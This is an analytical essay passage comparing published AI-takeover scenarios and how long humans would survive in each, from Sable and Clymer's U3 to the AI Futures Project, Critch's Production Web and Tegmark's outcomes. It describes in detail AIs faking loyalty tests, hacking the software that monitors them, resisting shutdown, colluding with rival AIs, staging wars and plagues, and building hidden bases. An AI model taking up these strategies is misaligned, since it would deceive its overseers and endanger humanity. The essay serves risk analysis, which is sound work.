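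That ending begins about three years after the overnight test, when Sable understands how its own mind works. It can now make itself smarter without changing its goals, and does so repeatedly. Within about a week it builds its first molecular factories. Later versions may copy themselves as often as once an hour, fast enough to turn one gram of machinery into a million tonnes in about 40 hours, given enough energy and raw material. Sable no longer needs human workers or even its humanoid robots.

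Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining people deliberately. The If Anyone Builds It website lists a poison and insect-sized drones among the technologies in this chapter, presumably for that purpose. According to SuperSummary, people would also die if Sable ignored them, because it would let the oceans boil to cool its fusion reactors. Anyone who survived that would starve when solar collectors covered the farmland, or when a swarm of panels around the Sun cut off the light.

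### A weaker AI, not a kinder one

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" has everyone die within the same second, but in a story he co-wrote three years later, people keep their jobs for years after the AI escapes. Sable, the AI in the story, is as indifferent to humans as the AI in the essay, and it lets some of them live only because it can't yet run a power station without them.

The AI in the essay develops molecular factories before it attacks, so it has a replacement workforce before anyone dies. Sable has to attack while it is still using human technology, and it can't build molecular factories until it becomes a superintelligence. Once it has them, it doesn't need people either.

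Yudkowsky and Soares more or less confirm this in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, another page on the book's website. They were trying to depict "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which could have made it a superintelligence almost at once. The story would then have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to the events of its third, skipping the plague, the humanoid robots and nearly all of the three years. Sable's attitude to humans would have been the same. They chose the slower version partly because readers find sudden leaps hard to believe.

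Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant their timeline as a best guess, though a very uncertain one by the time it reaches 2030. Yudkowsky and Soares chose three years from a range that they think also includes nearly zero. So the two scenarios are not independent forecasts that agree on a delay of two or three years.

An AI that needs human workers has a reason to look after them whatever its goals are, so good treatment during this period is very weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. People living through either story could easily miss this. In *AI 2027*, confidence in the AI grows with every week that passes without treachery. In the second year of Sable's plague, a patient whose treatment was working would probably see that as evidence that the AI was on their side.

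### Building a base with human help

Agent-5 and Sable both need to control some things that humans can't easily take away. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that even AIs no cleverer than people could gain such control. His argument, an alternative to the "standard" one about superintelligence, relies on the number of AIs. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years) or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces.

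He expects people to create these copies for ordinary commercial reasons and to give them work throughout the economy. Nearly all of them behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. But most of them run in a few large data centres, which humans could shut down or bomb, so they need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build robots or weapons in safety. Human allies might buy the land for them, or a government might agree to protect it. The AIs might also use a company's servers and fake the records to show that they were working for the company.

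Karnofsky describes how humans could lose, and counts being killed, enslaved or confined as defeat. The AIs' headquarters in his scenario has to be strong enough to win but doesn't have to include a chip factory. AIs that won from such a base might therefore still need human labour for years, like the AI in story C of the first section's example.

In June 2023 Carl Shulman, whose earlier work led to Davidson's report on the speed of AI progress, gave a fuller account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He thinks the decisive failure could happen early, without people noticing. People use software to monitor and correct an AI, and if the AI can hack the computers running it, the AI can control what the software reports. People then believe they have solved the alignment problem and keep supplying the AI with servers, factories and robots. Humans could still physically destroy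 the servers at this stage, so the AI remains vulnerable until it has infrastructure that works without people or has control of human society.

Shulman had described the construction work in the first part of the interview. He told Patel that once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, manual labour is the scarcest resource. Factories made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but there were billions of people, most of whom did little manual work. An AI could use a phone and a headset to coach untrained people through skilled construction. These workers would start by converting car factories to make robots. The car industry made more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimated that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. The estimate is reasonable, since 60 million cars of 1.5 tonnes each weigh as much as a billion robots of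 90 kilograms each.

Shulman estimates that in less than a year the robots would be doing more physical work than all humans, and that their numbers would then double within months. This is much faster than in *AI 2027*, where the zones take a full year to reach a rate of 12 million robots a year. If Shulman is right, an AI could replace its human workers in perhaps half the time that Agent-5 and Consensus-1 need. Raw materials and the time it takes to convert factories might slow it down, and Shulman notes that converting American industry in the Second World War took several years.

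An AI that waits until robots can replace people can take over very easily. Shulman told Patel that people might find out only when they gave their largely automated army an order and it didn't obey. But he can also see why some AIs would act sooner, since a newer model might replace them or someone might discover them while they waited. Such an AI might threaten to kill most of humanity with a biological weapon if anyone attacked its servers, and promise to treat people well if they left it alone. Governments would have to choose between probable immediate death and an offer that might be honest. Meanwhile, the AI would be building robots that could survive without humans.

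In this version the AI acts openly before it has secure control. People know they face a hostile AI, perhaps for years, and can still try to catch up with it or disarm it. If they die anyway, it might be only weeks after the AI gains secure control, even though the threat had been public for much longer.

Shulman's last point is that an AI could kill everyone sooner, before it can replace the world's workforce, because it only needs enough equipment to start again. He calls a facility with this equipment a seed. It would be remote and well protected, with the tools to make the tools that would gradually rebuild an industrial economy. Once an AI had a few seeds, it would be free to use weapons of mass destruction on everything else, including most of its own servers. Losing individual copies of itself might not matter to it, since its developers had been creating and deleting copies all along.

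Building a seed would be very hard. With current technology it would have to be enormous, because the supply chains for chips are enormous, and a compact version would need manufacturing methods that don't exist yet. It would also grow slowly. A seed with 10,000 robots that doubled in number every year would take about ten years to reach ten million. Consensus-1 would have no reason to accept that delay, because it has no rival and many people are willing to build its factories, though an AI that expected a rival to destroy it next month might.

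## Humans lose their means of living gradually

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human power that nobody plans, unlike the scenarios so far, in which the AIs all have a plan for taking power. Companies and governments hand one task after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, until people can no longer control the institutions that keep them alive. These scenarios usually have no open action and no clear date of secure control, so the time to death is hard to measure even within a story.

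### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in two parts how AI could cause a catastrophe. He argued that an AI catastrophe would probably not involve one malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

Part I is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is better at reducing the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime. As AI does more of the work, institutions get better at hitting their targets but serve the purpose behind them less well. Police forces cut complaints by suppressing them, and companies make more of their profit by manipulating customers. Investors still own shares in these companies, but when they try to use their wealth to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. For a while people spot such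 problems and fix them. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and depend on the same trial and error. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

Christiano describes no deaths in Part I. It ends with humans unable to influence where their society is going, and he imagines "us" spreading through the stars, with today's values as one minor force among many. Billions of people could live comfortably in that world, so anyone who uses Part I as an extinction scenario has to assume that extinction follows.

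Part II adds AI systems that seek influence. Training could produce them by accident, because performing well in training helps a system gain influence. At first they make themselves useful and look harmless. Now and then one misbehaves openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. But the world gradually becomes so automated that people could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few systems fail, which causes more to fail. At that point the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well.

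Christiano expects this to cause "lots of obvious destruction", but he gives no date or number of deaths. The loss of control and the deaths come at almost the same time, after years of growing dependence on AI. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find it ignored, much as in Shulman's account. Only Part II implies deaths, since Part I describes just a loss of control.

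### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, continued the story to the last human in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many AI systems are powerful, not just one. His main example, the Production Web, goes as follows:

1. Technology companies sell an AI assistant that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
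2. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can agree deals faster. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can soon operate without any supplies from outside.
3. Within a few years most of these companies replace all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Nobody can win a court case against them, since consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.
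5. People finally agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs.
6. The companies no longer have to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Each company in this story aims for something like maximum production in its own industry, and none wants to kill anyone. The exact goals of each company's software are a by-product of training that nobody fully understands.

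Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules boom, and strict countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

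Competition keeps automation going in the Production Web. A company that kept its human managers out of principle would lose business to companies that didn't, and if only one country banned automation, it would lose out to its neighbours. The story is therefore possible without a hostile AI, but only if nobody can halt the competition. If the major governments agreed on a limit to automation and enforced it, the process could stop at the second step.

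The slow versions have no dates. In the fast version, the "flash economy", dozens of automated trading organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They build free houses and give some homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. At the start of the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. At that rate, a one-hectare factory and its descendants would cover all the world's land in about 13 days. Critch has this stage last for months, so a shortage of materials or power must be slowing it down for most of that time. He doesn't say when the last person dies.

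### The abandonment of farming

Critch later wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. The paper sorts stories of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended it. Its story of unintentional omnicide includes dates up to 2030, but none for the end of farming or the deaths that follow.

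| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2026 | In many sectors, companies routinely use language models for business correspondence |
| 2027 | Humanoid robots start to become commonplace, and reach perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities |
| 2028–2029 | People argue about whether robots are conscious, and a growing number of jurisdictions give some of them legal rights |
| 2030 | Robots join the workforce as legal persons and overtake humans at almost every remaining job |
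| Not dated | Farming ends, and most of the remaining humans starve within a few years |

Robots that are legal persons can earn and spend money, and in some countries they can stand for office. Humans become a minority of both consumers and voters, so they lose most of their buying power and their political power at about the same time.

Starvation is the main immediate cause of death. In one region after another, landowners find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines are more profitable than crops. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines also rises in some places. If farming ended worldwide in 2035, most people would be dead before 2040, but Critch and Tsimerman don't commit to a year. They present the story as a possibility to avoid.

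By a rough estimate, a hectare of good wheat land brings in about $1,500 a year, while solar panels on the same land could produce about $30,000 worth of electricity. Farmers still grow wheat because people need only a limited amount of electricity and would pay almost anything for food if it ran short. Farming would disappear only if the machines' demand for power kept growing and people had too little money to outbid them, so people would have to lose their income before they lost the farmland.

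The machines in the story also deliberately kill a few humans "as pests" when they protest violently. Critch and Tsimerman still class the omnicide as unintentional, which fits their definitions because most people starve instead. But the story would be hard to sustain without those killings, because hungry people could walk onto the solar farms and tear up the panels if the machines were unwilling to hurt anyone. The story therefore needs machines that use force to protect property, even though they have no hostile motive.

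### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed explanation of how people might lose control. Its argument was later published at a machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

People influence large institutions in obvious ways, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions also serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, which give other companies a reason to produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a bad ruler has some reason to keep the population healthy and avoid a mutiny. Culture needs people to spread it, so a belief that quickly killed everyone who held it would not spread far.

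AI weakens this pressure by offering a substitute for people. A company can replace its staff, a government can tax AI companies and use automated police, and AI systems can write most of what people read and watch. None of these changes requires an AI to seek power. Each could benefit the people who make it. For example, a government with automated tax offices might provide better services for a while.

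The changes also reinforce one another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money. But people would then rely on the state when it needs them less, and the companies could spend some of their wealth on influencing politics and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on taxing its citizens. The comparison is good evidence that governments become less accountable when they don't need people's taxes, but much weaker evidence that people would die. Qatar supports its citizens generously, even though they are a small minority of the population and foreign workers do most of the work. But Qatar's rulers are human and have relatives and allies among those citizens, ties that a government run mostly by AI might lack.

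People are relatively disempowered when their share of wealth and influence shrinks, even if they live well, and absolutely disempowered when they can't secure what they need. As an invented example, suppose total human income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold, so humans' share of income falls to a fiftieth of what it was. If food prices stay the same, people can buy twice as much food as before. If demand from AI-run businesses for land and energy makes food five times as expensive, people can buy only 40% as much and they starve, even though their relative disempowerment is the same in both cases.

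### From lost influence to death

Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly that humans could permanently lose influence, and say only that extinction would plausibly follow. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. People could die out because they lose their incomes, because industry damages the environment, or because they have too few children. These causes would act at very different speeds.

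Losing income is the most direct way for people to lose their means of living. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), AI displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford basic survival needs. Much of the remedy the paper suggests comes at the end of this sequence, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. People without savings could die within months of food becoming unaffordable.

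Poverty alone probably wouldn't kill everyone. Without wages, people who own valuable shares could still buy food, and subsistence farmers could eat what they grow. The farmers would starve only if they also lost their land, through debt, taxes, a change in the law or force. At least the last few hundred million people would therefore starve only if property rights failed as well as wages.

Environmental damage would affect even rich people, who can't easily buy their own supply of breathable air. This makes it a more plausible route to extinction than poverty, though parts of it would be slow. Burning fossil fuels at today's rate would take roughly 3,000 years to use up a tenth of the oxygen in the air, and an economy that consumed oxygen a hundred times as fast would take about 30. Fresh water and farmland could run out much sooner, and the climate could in principle also become intolerable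 much sooner if AI-run industry produced enough heat.

People with entertaining AI companions and no economic reason to raise children might have very few, which could shrink the population without shortening anyone's life. Critch and Tsimerman leave this scenario out because it is less abrupt than killing, and apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. If each generation were half the size of the one before, and generations were 30 years apart, eight billion people would have about eight million descendants after 300 years. That would not meet Greenblatt's definition of extinction, which sets a limit of 300 years after takeover. If births stopped completely, the last human would die after little more than a century. Averaging either timeline with that of a story in which people starve in the 2030s makes no sense.

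### Could owners and voters stop it?

Much of the wealth in these stories legally belongs to humans, at least at first. Christiano raised this problem with Critch in 2021. He argued that if the AI running a company does what its shareholders want, it should work hard to get them food and clean air when these are running out, and it should have warned them years earlier.

Critch argues that boards of directors would gradually give up the chance to say what they want. At first, a board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down and competitors hold fewer of them, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that an AI is simply misaligned if it keeps its board satisfied from day to day while knowing that its actions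 will lead to the board members' deaths. He is right that this is a severe failure by the AI and not a small side effect of competition, but Critch could still be right that competition is why companies would tolerate it.

Christiano also doubted that competition would penalise companies much for looking after people. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of income and a more generous one reinvests 95%. He estimated that the generous owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. A simple compound-growth calculation puts the loss at about a third. Either way, the generous owner would be far richer than at the start and could easily afford food. Competition could remove such owners only through something harsher than slower growth, such as war, theft or AI systems that ignore their instructions.

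Voters could act through governments. Carl Shulman argued in the same debate that a handful of powerful states could force a slowdown, since they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. He thinks their leaders would be far more motivated than they are on climate change, because their own lives would be at risk, as with nuclear weapons. His argument depends on AI advisers not lying to leaders about the danger. Critch was less confident that states would cooperate. He gave at least a 10% chance to a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually gave up control of their technology until humanity died out.

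Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would be enough, because they expect AI to weaken voting along with people's other means of control. Voters might elect a government that promised to protect them, but that government would need AI to run its ministries and compete with other countries. In the version of the Production Web where regulators demand detailed reports, some people ask the government to shut the companies down, but officials find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

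*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, lost jobs weaken politics, weaker politics leads to more lost jobs, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies also have feedback in the other direction, such as political movements and new laws. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity".

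This is a fair criticism of any story in which billions of people lose their livelihoods and hardly react. It applies less to Critch and Tsimerman, whose humans do protest but are too late to win. The outcome depends on whether people resist while they still run the power stations and make up most of the army, and early hardship would make them more likely to. In the Production Web, generous pensions and cheap goods remove the reasons to resist until resistance is hopeless. A sudden rise in unemployment in the first year might do more to save people in that story than a comfortable transition.

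### Could one AI take over first?

An AI that can replace managers, engineers and soldiers may also be able to seize power. If it wanted to, it would have no reason to wait for farmland to disappear. Mowshowitz thinks other failures could happen earlier and faster, particularly if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails. He still considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem, because it could ruin a world that survived those dangers.

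Christiano accepts much of this objection. His story assumes that people already use AI across much of the economy, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If progress is fast enough, he expects something closer to the sudden takeover that he calls a caricature. The basic problems would be similar but would occur inside one AI laboratory.

Critch thought in 2021 that a takeover by one system was the less likely danger, with a chance of at most about 3%. He expected several AI systems and companies to have similar abilities and to trade or fight with one another. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their mechanism does not require any AI to seek power. It could operate even if every AI obeyed its owner, as long as owners kept replacing people with AI. The objection therefore works best against a gradual scenario whose AIs are badly misaligned and very capable, since those AIs would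 need some reason not to attack. The threat from other AIs could be one such reason.

A scenario can also combine the gradual and sudden stories. In story B of the first section's example, companies automate the whole supply chain for commercial reasons before an AI attacks. That AI would not need the years of political manoeuvring in *AI 2027*. The deaths would be sudden, but they would come after people had spent years handing their work to machines.

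## Humans survive under AI rule

Some published scenarios end with people still alive under an AI they can't remove. The AI might keep people alive because it needs their work, because it has made a bargain it can't easily break, or because it cares about them a little. It stops needing their work once robots can do it well enough, so people's long-term survival depends on the bargain or on the AI's values.

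Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* is the clearest case because it separates mass death from extinction. In the scenario, an AI kills 97% of humanity within months. A few years later, it becomes able to kill the survivors but decides not to.

### How most people die

A fictional company called OpenEye builds an AI called U3. In March 2026, U3 takes control of OpenEye's data centres. From then on it decides the result of every experiment, so it passes tests of its loyalty. It lets foreign spies steal one copy of itself, and another copy gets onto the internet. The copy on the internet earns money and founds biotechnology companies, whose staff think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

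U3 then plants false intelligence that makes the United States and China each expect an attack from the other, and starts a war between them with a faked order. Once both have used up most of their long-range missiles, it releases several engineered diseases, which also ruin crops. It offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders. Russia accepts, and the United States and China respond with nuclear strikes on Russian cities. They also fire their remaining missiles at U3's bases, but many of the bases are decoys. By January 2027 only 3% of people, about 240 million, are alive.

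Clymer dates the outbreak to June, which conflicts with a war that starts in July 2026. August fits the other details better. U3 starts developing the diseases in March, takes about four months, and releases them four weeks later, and the survivors brood over what people could have done before September. The deaths of 97% of humanity take about five months if the outbreak is in August, or about seven if it is in June.

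It is also hard to say when U3 has secure control. Clymer writes that humanity has already lost in early 2026, which would put most deaths several months after that point. But U3 only expects to win a fight against intact armies, and it starts the war because it prefers not to risk one. Control might instead become secure in late 2026, as the armies run out of weapons and can't find experts to repair them or make more. In that case many of the victims die before U3 has secure control, so it makes little sense to count their time to death from that point.

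### Why U3 can't wait for robots

In August 2026 people outnumber robots by a million to one, so the world has about 8,000 humanoid robots. U3 is years away from self-sufficiency when it attacks, and it kills most of the people who could have worked for it.

It does this mainly because of other AIs. In late 2025 OpenEye's closest American competitors are only four months behind, and a Chinese company is seven months behind. Some rival systems are loyal to their developers, and one, Claudius, warns officials that U3 is misaligned. The officials ignore the warning because companies that are behind have an obvious motive to slow the leader. U3 secretly replaces some rivals with imitations that share its goals, but others are too well defended and grow more capable every day.

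U3 could try to gain power peacefully, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, but it would have to wait for heads of state to put it in charge of their armies and for chief executives to let it run their companies. People make such decisions slowly, through memos and committees, and U3 doesn't think it has the time.

The plague destroys the economy that both humans and rival AIs depend on. U3 has already hidden bases on every major continent, stocked with batteries, AI hardware, excavators and manufacturing equipment, so it expects to rebuild faster than anyone else. This gives it a coherent reason to attack early. U3 leads by only four months and has about five years of building to do, so it can't count on still being ahead when its robots are ready. Clymer weakens this explanation by never saying what happens to the rivals after the outbreak. Most would presumably lose power when the grid failed,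 but one in a well-protected military data centre might keep running and remain a threat.

### Working for U3

Before the attack, U3 picks out criminal groups and cult leaders it can easily manipulate, and vaccinates them or sends them protective suits. As the economy collapses, it invites them to its bases, where they make simple goods such as radios, cameras and vaccines. U3 watches them constantly, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears by the next morning. In January 2027, its soldiers start collecting other survivors from their attics and telling them that a colder AI would have done the same. By 2029, U3 is building nuclear power plants.

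One reader commented on Clymer's post that 3% of humanity couldn't maintain all the industry an AI needs, so U3 would soon stop working. There are 240 million survivors, more than the population of Brazil, so the main problem is their condition and skills. They are people who happened to have a way of filtering their air, many are starving, and few would know how to make chips. The best reply is that U3 doesn't have to keep the old economy going. It has its own stock of hardware, and if chips last five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimated, it has until the early 2030s to start making new ones.

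By 2031 robots outnumber human workers, but Clymer doesn't say how many survivors work for U3. The 8,000 robots of 2026 would have to double about every four months for five years to outnumber 100 million workers, or every eight or nine months to outnumber one million. The slower pace seems more plausible in a ruined world, but it would mean that most survivors have no job. Well before 2031, U3 would have to be feeding them for some reason other than their work.

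### The grain of morality

When U3 no longer needs workers, it could kill everyone who is left. Clymer writes that it still has "a grain of morality" from its early training, which is enough for it to spare the few resources needed to keep people alive and happy. It builds large glass domes that protect them from the contaminated environment and rapidly rising temperatures. People there tend gardens and have robot servants. Some learn to enjoy life again, while others feel they live in a zoo.

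U3 can have the same concern for people throughout, kill nearly eight billion of them on its way to power, and keep the rest alive afterwards, because sparing people would require it to give up much more in 2026 than in 2031. Suppose, using invented numbers, that U3 would give up 1% of everything it hopes to gain to keep people alive. In 2026, calling off the attack might cut its chance of beating its rivals from 90% to 50%, which is far more than it would accept. In 2031, the domes might take 0.001% of its resources, which it would gladly give up.

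In Clymer's story, U3's small concern for humans is enough to prevent extinction, but to prevent the mass death, U3 would have to care enough about them to risk losing. How likely an AI is to care even slightly is a separate question.

Clymer's reason for U3 to keep maintaining the domes is that they take few resources, but he gives no reason for its morality to last. His account of how U3 became misaligned suggests that it might not. U3 starts with an ethical character learned from the internet. Training for reward erodes this character, and U3 then keeps reflecting on its values in private and changing them until they are unrecognisable. Some OpenEye staff worry about a "ratcheting effect", in which good goals have some chance of turning bad at each step of thought and bad goals stay bad, so an AI becomes more likely to end up with bad goals the longer it thinks. By the same argument, U3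 could lose its remaining morality after 2031.

Nobody is training U3 by then, which removes one cause of change in its values. It might also act to protect the values it has. But the people in the domes can't live outside, so they would die if U3 stopped maintaining the glass, even if it never turned hostile.

### A bargain between rival AIs

Rival AIs save most people in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026). The scenario makes two main changes to the group's earlier *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, and its misaligned model, Agent-4, resists when the government tries to shut it down. The events still take place in 2027, mainly so that readers can compare the two stories.

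One competitor, Elaris Labs, builds a model called Elara-3 that is mostly loyal to its developers. The other competitor's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Public anger over these deaths and unemployment pushes the government to watch AI companies more closely. After a memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, officials have Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

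By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has formed an alliance with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned and soon takes the name Deep-2. In November Agent-4 releases itself online and offers to help dozens of governments, and more than a dozen start using it. The two AIs gain influence over weapons in several countries but estimate that an attack would have only a 10% chance of success. Waiting would lower their chances, because the United States has far more chips and Elara-3 would soon overtake them. They try to provoke a major war, but when the United States responds to an Iranian strike on a data centre without escalating further, they offer Elara-3 a deal instead.

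Under the deal, Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 can also do as it likes with Earth. Together, Agent-4 and Deep-2 exchange a 10% chance of everything for a certain 75%, while the United States gives up something like a 90% chance of everything for a certain 25%. This would be a bad trade for the United States if it cared only about its average share of space. Elara-3 accepts because a war would kill many people and because, like the humans it represents, it prefers a smaller certain share to the risk of losing everything. A quarter of space is far more than people need if they mainly want to stay alive.

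By Greenblatt's definition this isn't an AI takeover, because an AI on the human side keeps a large share of power and the other two AIs get theirs through a deal. In 2029 people get a basic income and household robots, and over the following decades they settle in space. Only people at the highest levels of the American government know about the division of space. The Chinese government signs what it believes is an arms control treaty, and Elara-3 later helps overthrow that government. People in China presumably survive, but under a world government led by the United States.

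### What rivals change

U3 and Agent-4 both expect other AIs to overtake them, so neither can spend years building robots. U3 attacks because it expects to win, while Agent-4 makes a deal because it expects to lose. Competition from other AIs can therefore lead to earlier deaths when an attack would probably succeed, and prevent deaths when it would probably fail.

Having several AIs negotiate isn't enough to protect people. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a treaty between two AIs saves nobody because neither of them cares about humans. In the later scenario, Elara-3 represents humans and has enough computing power to demand terms. The AI Futures Project scenario gives a sensible reason to expect such an ally, since having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment. It also makes it more likely that at least one produces a dangerous system.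 The author admits that Elaris succeeds partly because the author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

In comments on the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo finds its sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. The author considers it plausible that the deal would collapse and the AIs would return to their takeover plan. The deal holds in the story largely because that branch is easier to model.

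### Can the bargain hold?

If an AI makes a deal because it is weak, it has a reason to break the deal once it gains power. The AI Futures Project scenario addresses this problem better than most scenarios do. At first, inspectors enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections that AI training needs. During 2028, factories make new chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the three systems designed to enforce both the public treaty and their secret agreement. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips and is more powerful than any of the parties.

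This gives people a reason to expect the peace to last, because Agent-4 would lose if it broke the agreement. But they have to trust Consensus-1 instead, and even its designers aren't entirely sure they gave it the right goals. Agent-4 and Deep-2 will also own three times as much of space as the human side. To keep people alive, Consensus-1 would have to stay stronger than both of them indefinitely, across enormous distances.

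One reader's comment on the AI Futures Project page points out that the deal would be difficult to make, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove to Elara-3 that they could do terrible damage but also want to hide their weapons. The objection is fair, though they might be able to demonstrate part of what they have. Another reader argues that a system built for global stability would eventually overrule its human supervisors and leave them with only the appearance of control. If so, people would survive but no longer be in control.

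The bargain in Clymer's story has none of this protection. Russia's government tests samples of U3's vaccines and crops, finds that they work, and surrenders completely. U3's soldiers then fit the country's leader with an explosive collar. After that, Russia has no leverage if U3 stops sending supplies, and the surrender doesn't protect its cities from other countries' missiles.

### Tegmark's zoo and its alternatives

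In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI. In five of them, a superintelligence exists outside human control and some people survive.

The zookeeper scenario is the closest of these to survival after a hostile takeover. In Conn's summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark suggests that keeping them would take few of the AI's resources, and that it might want a small breeding population as an entertaining curiosity, much as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. He expects these humans to live less fulfilling lives than they could, since people design zoos more for visitors than for pandas.

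"Some humans" could mean very few. If the AI kept 5,000 people out of eight billion, more than 99.9999% of humanity would be gone. Tegmark doesn't say what happens to everyone else, so the outcome doesn't specify when they would die.

An AI's curiosity about humans also seems a poor basis for their lasting survival. In the same chapter, Tegmark points out that modern computers can run spreadsheet programs from the 1980s, but hardly anyone finds this interesting enough to do. He thinks a digital copy of a human might interest a far more intelligent being about as much as a simulated mouse or snail interests a person. An AI that had already recorded everything it wanted to know about humans might stop keeping any alive.

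Human survival is more secure in his second route to the zoo. Developers design an AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself, and it does so by confining them and entertaining them with virtual reality and drugs. The AI does what its designers literally asked for, and people survive as long as it keeps that goal.

In two of Tegmark's other outcomes, the AI wants people to be happy. The benevolent dictator rules openly. It keeps people under constant surveillance, lets them choose among districts with different ways of life, and bans anyone from building a rival. The protector god hides and helps people in small ways that they mistake for luck. Both AIs have a good reason to keep people alive indefinitely, but only because Tegmark assumes their values are good.

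The gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and it interferes as little as possible. It removes the danger from rival AIs for as long as it works. But keeping people alive isn't one of its goals, so it wouldn't stop them from wiping themselves out in a nuclear war. Unlike the people in U3's domes, people in this outcome can feed themselves.

In the libertarian utopia, many superintelligences agree to respect private property, including human property. People sell a little land to the machines for a permanent income. Tegmark doubts that this would last. The machines don't need humans for anything, so it isn't clear why they would go on respecting human property, and one of them might defeat the others. Even if they kept to the rules, they could persuade people to sell them most of the land. He rejects the idea that AIs would protect humans out of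 gratitude, pointing out that people aren't grateful enough to their own genes to give up birth control.

| | What keeps people alive | Reason to expect it to last |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer, workers until 2031 | Usefulness | None, since robots replace them |
| Clymer, after 2031 | The AI's values | Keeping them is cheap |
| AI Futures Project | A bargain | A stronger AI enforces it |
| Zookeeper | The AI's curiosity, or a goal its designers chose | Keeping them is cheap |
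| Dictator or protector god | The AI's values | The AI wants people to be happy |
| Gatekeeper | An AI that leaves people alone | It prevents rivals, but not other disasters |
| Libertarian utopia | A bargain over property | The AIs' agreement, which Tegmark doubts would hold |

### Alive when the story stops

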